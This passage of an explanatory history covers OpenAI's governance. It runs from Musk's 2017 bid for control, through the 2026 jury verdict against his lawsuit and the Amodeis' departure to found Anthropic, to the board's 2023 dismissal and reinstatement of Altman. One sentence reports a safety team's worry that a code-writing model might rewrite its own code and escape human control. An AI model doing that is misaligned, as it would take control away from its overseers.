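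On September 13, Musk described the board he wanted. He would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three more seats. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25 percent of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. He doubted his share would matter much, because in his experience good directors hardly ever fought over a single vote.

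Under the plan, Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority on the seven-member board for as long as they liked, a flaw that nobody mentioned in the emails. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. The other three directors could also block newcomers, but this would not have helped them because they were already in the minority. Neither side would have had such a majority on the nine-member board that DeepMind's founders were proposing to Alphabet.

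Two days later Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI says Musk intended it as the new structure.

### Why did Sutskever and Brockman object?

On September 20, when he and Brockman were about to commit themselves, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email that he and Brockman had signed, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". The two wrote that they had kept quiet about their concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

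Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wanted to work with Musk so much that they offered to give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that the proposed company structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but they replied that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated being one. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual.

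OpenAI's founders had made the same argument against Google. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to create a structure that let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Even if Musk meant every promise, he might change his mind once he had the power, and nobody could then stop him.

They had doubts about Altman too. He also wanted to be chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. They had been unable to trust his judgment fully because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine learning term for what a system is trying to minimize. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they praised him for insisting on the issue of long-term control when they had been ready to ignore it. The published emails include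 no reply to the questions about his motives, and Sutskever still distrusted Altman in 2023, when he helped dismiss him.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also admit that they had not pressed the question of control because they expected to make money within two or three years and thought their shares were good enough. This is direct evidence that the prospect of money had made them less careful before OpenAI was a company.

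Musk replied nine minutes later. He called it "the final straw" and told them to either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

By September 22, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee not to leave for another venture. Altman told her he had lost a lot of trust in them and was taking ten days away to think. The founders had agreed to drop the company but had not settled who should control AGI.

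### Why did Musk leave?

The nonprofit still could not pay for the computers. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, while Brockman and Sutskever believed hundreds of millions were possible. In January 2018 they considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold digital tokens to pay for computing. Members of the safety team worried about unintended effects. Musk refused to support the offering because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

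On January 31 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman wanted a major expansion, but he also wanted to keep what he called the moral high ground. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and he wanted OpenAI to try to remain a nonprofit and refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

An hour later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, sent Musk a different plan. He argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach Google's scale. By publishing its research it might be "making things worse", since Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more computers. Karpathy thought the most promising option was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build self-driving cars, which he expected to work in two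 or three years, and Tesla would use the income to pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman, calling it "exactly right". He thought even Tesla had only a small chance of counterbalancing Google.

The Tesla plan might have solved the shortage of money, but it would have made the problem of control worse. Musk ran Tesla, and its directors owed a duty to shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised that duty in September, when Musk wanted to buy the chip company Cerebras through Tesla. According to OpenAI, the Tesla plan came with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla.

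Musk may have believed that only Tesla could stop Google, or he may have wanted OpenAI's researchers for his own company. The emails fit either motive, and he could easily have had both.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on February 20, 2018. The public explanation, that Tesla's work on AI might create a conflict of interest, was true but left out the proposal OpenAI had just rejected. That December, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%" and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

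By then Altman was working on another solution. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies might invest in OpenAI for a return capped at 50 times their money. A year later this idea became the capped-profit company, in which the nonprofit's board kept legal control. OpenAI says it sent Musk the announcement in advance and that he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company. On paper, the new structure met Sutskever and Brockman's main demand, that no one person control the technology, because control lay with a small board that nobody outside OpenAI had chosen.

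### Did someone take a charity?

Musk argues that he gave money to a charity and that Altman and Brockman took it for themselves. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that he said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he told the jury he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to "stealing the charity". On this view, a company may earn money for a charity but may not overshadow it and make its founders billionaires.

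OpenAI responded that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers said Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control of the company (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

The emails weaken the simple version of Musk's story. A month before the launch, he suggested an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit". In 2017 he demanded most of the shares in a for-profit OpenAI and had someone register such a company. He had also agreed in 2016 that OpenAI would share less of its science over time.

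But OpenAI's reading proves less than it seems to, because a donor can propose a company, fail to get it, and then give money only on condition that the organization stays a nonprofit. Musk did something close to this on September 20, 2017, so that exchange is better evidence for him than anything from 2015. That evidence is limited because he demanded a commitment from people to stay and did not say how long OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit. Brockman's later phrase, "Try our best to remain a non-profit", stated an aim without guaranteeing it.

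Musk eventually complained. In October 2022 someone at OpenAI, evidently Altman, drafted a reply to him that began "I agree this feels bad" and offered him shares again. According to the draft, OpenAI had seen no alternative, given the capital it needed, and its board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. Musk's silence in the published emails from 2018 and 2019 is weaker evidence, because OpenAI selected many of them.

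Both readings can be partly right. Musk wanted a company he controlled, and the people who refused him later built one that made some of them very rich. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman objected to anyone having absolute control, so keeping Musk out did not by itself satisfy their objection.

### What did the court decide?

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and began a federal case that August. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but only two were left when the trial began, according to Fortune (2026). He dropped his fraud claims the Friday before jury selection. He still accused the defendants of breach of charitable trust (breaking the terms on which he gave money) and unjust enrichment (keeping benefits that in fairness were not theirs). He also accused Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, of aiding the breach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported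 that he wanted Altman removed, and he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion because it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. She also saw signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026, she still thought the evidence was unclear but let the charitable trust claim go to trial.

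The judge split the trial into a liability phase and, if necessary, a remedies phase, and made the jury advisory, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. This means she decides whether to adopt the jury's findings.

Jury selection began on April 27, 2026, and the trial lasted three weeks. In closing, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said the defendants could not win unless the jurors believed Altman. OpenAI's side replied that all the documents supported Altman and none supported Musk (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026)). That was an exaggeration, given Musk's email of September 20, 2017.

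On May 18, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that both claims came too late, so they did not have to choose between the two men (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The statute of limitations, which sets the deadline for suing, was three years, according to Fortune (2026). Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

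| Question in the case | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Musk's gifts create a charitable trust? | None from the jury; "a toss-up" to the judge in 2025 |
| Did Altman and Brockman break its terms or enrich themselves unjustly? | None |
| Did Microsoft help them? | None |
| Did Musk lose his right to complain by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival? | None |
| Did Musk sue in time? | No |

Michigan Public (2026) wrote that the jury "sidestepped" the questions at the heart of the case. The jury found that the claim was filed too late, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

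The jurors evidently believed that Musk knew enough to sue by about August 2021, three years before he filed his federal case. OpenAI had a capped-profit company by then but had not released ChatGPT. This fits OpenAI's argument that Musk had known of its plans for years and sued only after it became a formidable competitor to xAI.

Even if the jury had reached a verdict on every question in the table, it would have decided only a donor's rights. The judge had kept extinction out of the trial, and nobody asked the jury whether seeking profit had made OpenAI less careful with AGI, which was the subject of its mission.

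### Where does the appeal stand?

The jury's only finding was about timing. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote in a post quoted by The Decoder (2026).

Appeals courts usually defer to a jury on questions of fact. According to DW, Gonzalez Rogers suggested this might make an appeal difficult, and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse, said appeals over such deadlines are very rare because the rule is usually clear (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*).

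As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Musk has filed the appeal, and there is no known ruling on one. Part of his lawsuit may still be pending, which could explain a delay, because a party in federal court normally can't appeal until the judge has resolved every claim. Swift (2026) reported on the day of the verdict that both sides were turning to a possible second phase on Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk won an order in July that could lead the court to consider those claims.

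To win this claim, Musk would have to show that the alliance with Microsoft harmed competition, but not that anyone broke a promise to a charity. He may struggle here too, since witnesses spent much of the trial describing how fiercely AI companies compete, and the judge remarked that there was "a lot of competition in this particular industry".

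## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI?

In 2017 OpenAI's founders refused to give Musk control of AGI, but they did not settle how far they could trust each other. In December 2020 Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela, policy director Jack Clark and several other colleagues. They launched Anthropic the next year. People who witnessed or have studied the split blame OpenAI's attitude to safety, Altman's honesty, or a struggle over power and credit. There is good evidence for each explanation, and Dario Amodei now gives distrust as the main reason.

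### What OpenAI promised in its charter

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter with four principles.

| Principle | What OpenAI promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | To use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, to avoid helping anyone "unduly concentrate power", and to minimize conflicts of interest | How much investors could take while the main duty was to humanity |
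| Long-term safety | To do the research needed to make AGI safe, to spread it through the field, and to help a careful project that came close to AGI first | Who would judge whether a rival was careful enough, and how close it was |
| Technical leadership | To stay at the leading edge, because advocacy alone "would be insufficient" | How to stay ahead without speeding up the race |
| Cooperative orientation | To work with other institutions and publish most of its research, though less in future | When to stop publishing, and who would decide |

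The merge-and-assist clause, part of the second principle, was meant to remove the reason to rush at the end of a race. If the runner-up has promised to stop and help, the leader can spend another year on testing without being overtaken. But the leader will slow down only if it believes the promise, so the promise has to be credible well before anyone is close to AGI.

Suppose DeepMind had announced in 2019 that it would probably build AGI by 2021. OpenAI would have had to decide whether DeepMind was "value-aligned", a term the charter does not define. It would also have had to judge whether the forecast was right, although DeepMind would probably have kept its best results secret. OpenAI would then have had to stop its competing work and offer its researchers, code or computers to a subsidiary of Google, the company its founders had set out to counter. The two laboratories would have had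 to negotiate the terms at that point, because OpenAI had left the details to "case-by-case agreements". DeepMind could also have refused, as Hassabis did when an OpenAI executive proposed something similar over dinner.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore get at most $1 billion, and if the stake became worth $5 billion, the nonprofit would keep the other $4 billion. A cap that high mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which its founders thought might happen if it built AGI. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

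The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to agree, in a purple box at the top of their contracts, that the charter came first even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also repeated the merger promise, which it said it would keep even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts" to investors.

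One director, Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Daniela Amodei, thought the new structure undervalued the nonprofit. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the episode in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #16*. According to notes from the time, Karnofsky voted against the structure, a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might be "a flag to investigate further", and someone then recorded his vote as an abstention. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it provided minutes that record an abstention.

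In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said it would license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. It said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus". Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if doing so went against its mission. OpenAI launched its first commercial product eleven months after the investment.

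### Could Microsoft block a merger?

Amodei pushed for the merge-and-assist clause when OpenAI wrote its charter, according to his own notes, which Tech Brew described in its summary of the New Yorker investigation. Before the Microsoft deal, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with keeping the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it.

In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and then made another colleague confirm it. Altman told the New Yorker that he did not remember this.

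Altman's answer covers the conversation but not the terms of the contract. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's choices more generally, telling Big Technology in 2025 that its decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had "become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic". That may be true, but few other companies had promised, as OpenAI had, to stop competing.

The provision would have greatly weakened the clause without making it meaningless. OpenAI could still have stopped training its own models, published its safety research or lent staff to a rival without a legal merger. But it would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with the rival, which was the fullest kind of help, and Microsoft had a billion dollars to lose if OpenAI joined forces with Google. A leading laboratory deciding whether to slow down would have had to wonder whether OpenAI could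 keep its word.

OpenAI continued to present the clause as a safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed it alongside the profit cap as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives "with a good outcome". If Amodei is right and no later contract had removed the provision, the safeguard had by then depended partly on Microsoft for more than three years.

In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise to superintelligence. This was arguably the situation the clause was written for, but OpenAI kept competing. Altman's 2026 principles did not include the promise, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

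### Two disputes over language models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam, fake news and impersonation. It cited the warning in its charter that OpenAI would publish less. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work and that it was "not sure" withholding the full model was right.

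OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, so that people could study the effects of each one before the next came out. It released a model with 345 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in May and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Outsiders argued about this too. Some compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which had also made fakes possible. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in the same magazine, argued the opposite and described GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of the original GPT. The decision does not seem to have divided Anthropic's future founders from their colleagues at OpenAI. Both Amodeis and Clark co-wrote the announcement, as did Sutskever and Alec Radford, the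 researcher behind the first GPT, neither of whom joined Anthropic.

GPT-3 was more divisive, though both sides wanted to build it. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao points out that scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback all began as safety projects at OpenAI and later made money for it. Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with. According to Hao, he also argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and hold the result back, so that it would have time to make the model safe before less careful developers caught up.

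Some researchers wanted to go more gradually. Amodei won, with support from Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and his project received 50 to 60 percent of OpenAI's computing power, according to Big Technology. But other people decided when to release the model and how to sell it.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, which lets other companies' programs use a model without having a copy of it. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, says the safety team worried that a model good at writing code might rewrite its own code and escape human control. GPT-3 could not do this, but the team was thinking about its successors. OpenAI's leaders released GPT-3 anyway and mostly overruled later requests for tighter controls.

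Those who favored release had a safety argument too. Mira Murati, who took over research and products when Amodei left, wrote that careful use of the models in products "allows us to gain experience with safe deployment". Amodei has since accepted part of this argument, saying in 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people".

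His own plan also had a weakness. A lead lasts only while competitors don't know how to catch up, and in May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's methods in a paper by Amodei's team. Hao writes that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. On the other hand, experience gained from a release is useful only if people can survive the first serious mistake, and Amodei's group was worried about models whose first serious mistake people might not survive.

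### Governments, colleagues and credit

The quarrels began well before the Microsoft deal. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin traced them in a Wall Street Journal history in March 2026, which To Vima reprinted. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, most of whom they did not name.

In the fall of 2017, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies and eventually help bring about an international agreement. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilize the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea amounted to treason and considered quitting.

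At least one dispute was plainly about who should have AGI. Clark told the New Yorker that Brockman wanted to create "a prisoner's dilemma", in which every country would pay because being the only one that hadn't would be dangerous. Executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor and dropped it after several employees talked about leaving. Brockman says he was not serious, but the discussion with a donor suggests that the idea was more than a joke.

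Other disagreements were about who should run OpenAI. In 2017 Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed, and between 10 and 20 percent of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, which horrified Amodei. After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised this. Amodei later learned that Altman had told the two men they could remove him as chief executive if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed the pact to the New Yorker, though Brockman called it informal and said Altman had volunteered it.

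When Radford's work on language models began to look important, Brockman wanted to join. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off the project. Daniela Amodei, who led it with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario listed the reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Brockman did not join the project.

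Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast despite having contributed less to it than he had, and angry in 2018 to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman emailed the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever when he was promoted to vice president. Altman also wrote that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

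A few months later Altman summoned the two Amodeis and accused them of trying to turn the board against him by getting other employees to complain to it. He said another executive had told him so. Daniela brought in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman told the New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused them only of "political behavior". In March 2020 he asked the leaders to review each other in writing, and Brockman wrote that Daniela abused her power by creating bureaucracy to get her way. She rebutted him point by point.

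Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo describing two kinds of company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by selling products, eventually including AGI. A "public good" company does safety research and deals with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

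### How the leavers' explanation changed

None of this anger appeared in the official announcement. OpenAI (2020) wrote on December 29 that Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to working with them. Amodei had told staff that he was proud of their work and that "we share the same goal".

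AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine employees besides the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In its launch statement, Anthropic (2021) said it would make large AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret, but did not name OpenAI. The same day, Waters and Kruppa (2021) reported disagreements over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment in the Financial Times article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*.

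Amodei's account of leaving was still mild in a July 2023 interview, which Fortune published as *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*. He described a group who believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that bigger models would keep improving and that size alone would not give them good values. He said they trusted each other and wanted to work together. He was more critical in 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leadership had not seemed to take seriously the importance of building AI well.

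In June 2026, Dario Amodei said in Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* that there had been valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". He said that people at Anthropic disagreed with him too, and that staying at OpenAI was hard because he felt he could not trust people whose values were not what they said they were.

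The harsher version is convenient for him now. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic's staff know its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. But he already distrusted Sam Altman while at OpenAI, where he wrote in private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The polite statements of 2020 and 2021 are probably less reliable, since people rarely attack a former employer while raising money.

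### Safety, trust or power?

The clearest support for the safety explanation is Amodei's ranked list. He put the merge-and-assist clause at the top when no one yet had a reason to construct a story about the split. But a general wish to slow down cannot explain why he left, because he accepted a promotion five months after he found the Microsoft provision, stayed for another year after that, and drove the scaling that made OpenAI's models worth selling.

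Some colleagues at OpenAI thought Dario Amodei was using safety as a way to take over the company. His terms for staying were that he report to the board and not work with Brockman. These give the colleagues' view some support because neither was a safety policy, and he didn't ask Altman to cancel the API or renegotiate with Microsoft. But reporting to the board would have let him raise concerns without going through Altman, who he believed had misled him about a contract, so he may have wanted that power for safety reasons. His refusal to work with Brockman is harder to explain that way, unless the plan to sell AGI to governments still worried him.

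Distrust connects these motives better than either of the others does. Hao writes that Amodei saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity, because Amodei took seriously the chance that AI could devastate civilization. Someone who expected AI to be an ordinary product might have tolerated the same behavior. Clark made a more practical complaint, telling Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views and only half working.

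## Why did OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman, and why did he return?

Four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, because they had concluded that they could not trust him. Dario Amodei had left the company three years earlier, also distrusting Altman. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

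For two years, most accounts of the dismissal relied on unnamed sources. Nearly everyone involved then testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, gave a deposition (recorded testimony before a trial) on October 1, 2025. In May 2026 the jury watched parts of the depositions of Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and of the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman and Sutskever testified in person. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so no court has ruled on whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

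All of these witnesses had something at stake. Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. But according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the court that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, so he had a strong reason not to harm the company.

### What power did the board have?

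OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to Microsoft or the other investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial that a nonprofit board oversees the people who manage the organization and may dismiss a chief executive who it decides is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000, but this part of his testimony is standard law.

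The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, were outsiders. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but said it had not been feasible until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, so Sutskever and the three outsiders made up a majority of the remaining six.

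The board had considerable legal power but little information about the company. McCauley had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure when she joined in 2018, but it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not knowing much (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

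### The case against Altman

Sutskever had been telling the three outside directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the directors a 52-page memo, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a memo about Brockman, which has not become public.

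The memo listed many smaller complaints rather than a single shocking act, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker, whom thezvi quotes. One complaint was that Altman had offered two people the same job. Toner similarly testified at the trial that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

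In her deposition, McCauley confirmed six things that had counted against Altman. Heath (2026) published the exchange in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* after a court unsealed it.

| Subject | What the directors objected to | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| New directors | Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | They took part in the talks |
| Changes to GPT-4 | Altman said a safety board had approved all three | He had made the claim to the board |
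| India | Altman did not mention a test of GPT-4 that had skipped a safety review | An employee told McCauley |
| ChatGPT | Altman did not tell the board before releasing it | Toner saw it on Twitter |
| Toner's seat | Altman claimed McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave | McCauley knew what she had said |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman claimed the legal department had said the model needed no safety review | They saw screenshots |

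Candidates for the safety seat included well-known researchers such as Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead, and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock. Altman was helping to choose the people who would supervise him, though a chief executive may reasonably want directors with business experience.

Toner also described two disputes that are not among the six items. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest, because Quora's product Poe used models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if someone was closely involved with a company training its own frontier models, which Quora was not doing. Toner thought Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had started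 to supervise the company more actively.

Altman also had not told the other directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies, although he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. They found out only because people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and he then asked questions by email.

Relations broke down completely in the fall. In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She later said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Altman had some reason to be annoyed, as even Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article and had at least once supported removing her. McCauley objected that Altman had made up her opinion to get his way.

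### The India test and GPT-4 Turbo

Three items in the table involve the deployment safety board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release. Altman's alleged fault in the India test was different from his alleged fault with GPT-4 Turbo, though news reports often confuse the two cases.

Microsoft released an early version of GPT-4 in India without completing a required review. McCauley learned of it when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored". The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the board, since Microsoft carried out the release and nobody has shown that he ordered it.

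The complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper model, is that Altman made a false statement about its safety review. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model, which The New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo, did not have to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and that his account did not match Altman's.

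It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a review. Sutskever, who had described the episode in his memo, testified that he did not know whether the model went through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, but the directors had no good way to check a model's safety themselves. Toner said that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that no clear-cut safety test existed. The board therefore needed to know whether experts had reviewed a model, and it relied mainly on Altman for that information.

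### From the dismissal to the return

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, writing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit as OpenAI's president.

In a tense call afterwards, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told the New Yorker that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not remember saying this. He testified at the trial that he was angry and hurt and did not want to return at first. But he told the New Yorker that he had turned his house into a "sort of government-in-exile" and that phone records showed him on calls for more than twelve hours a day.

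OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would collapse without Altman, and that a collapse would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her remark follows from the charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing if a safer project came close to AGI. If OpenAI itself had become dangerous, closing it could have served humanity. Many people later treated the remark as fanatical. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that she was "definitely" not right in November 2023.

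On Sunday, November 19, the board said it stood by its decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the 78 text messages Murati and Altman exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m., Altman asked whether things were going well or badly. Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad," and told him the directors wanted to install a new chief executive that night. The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

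On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, threatened in a signed letter to join them. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to dismiss Altman, because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" otherwise.

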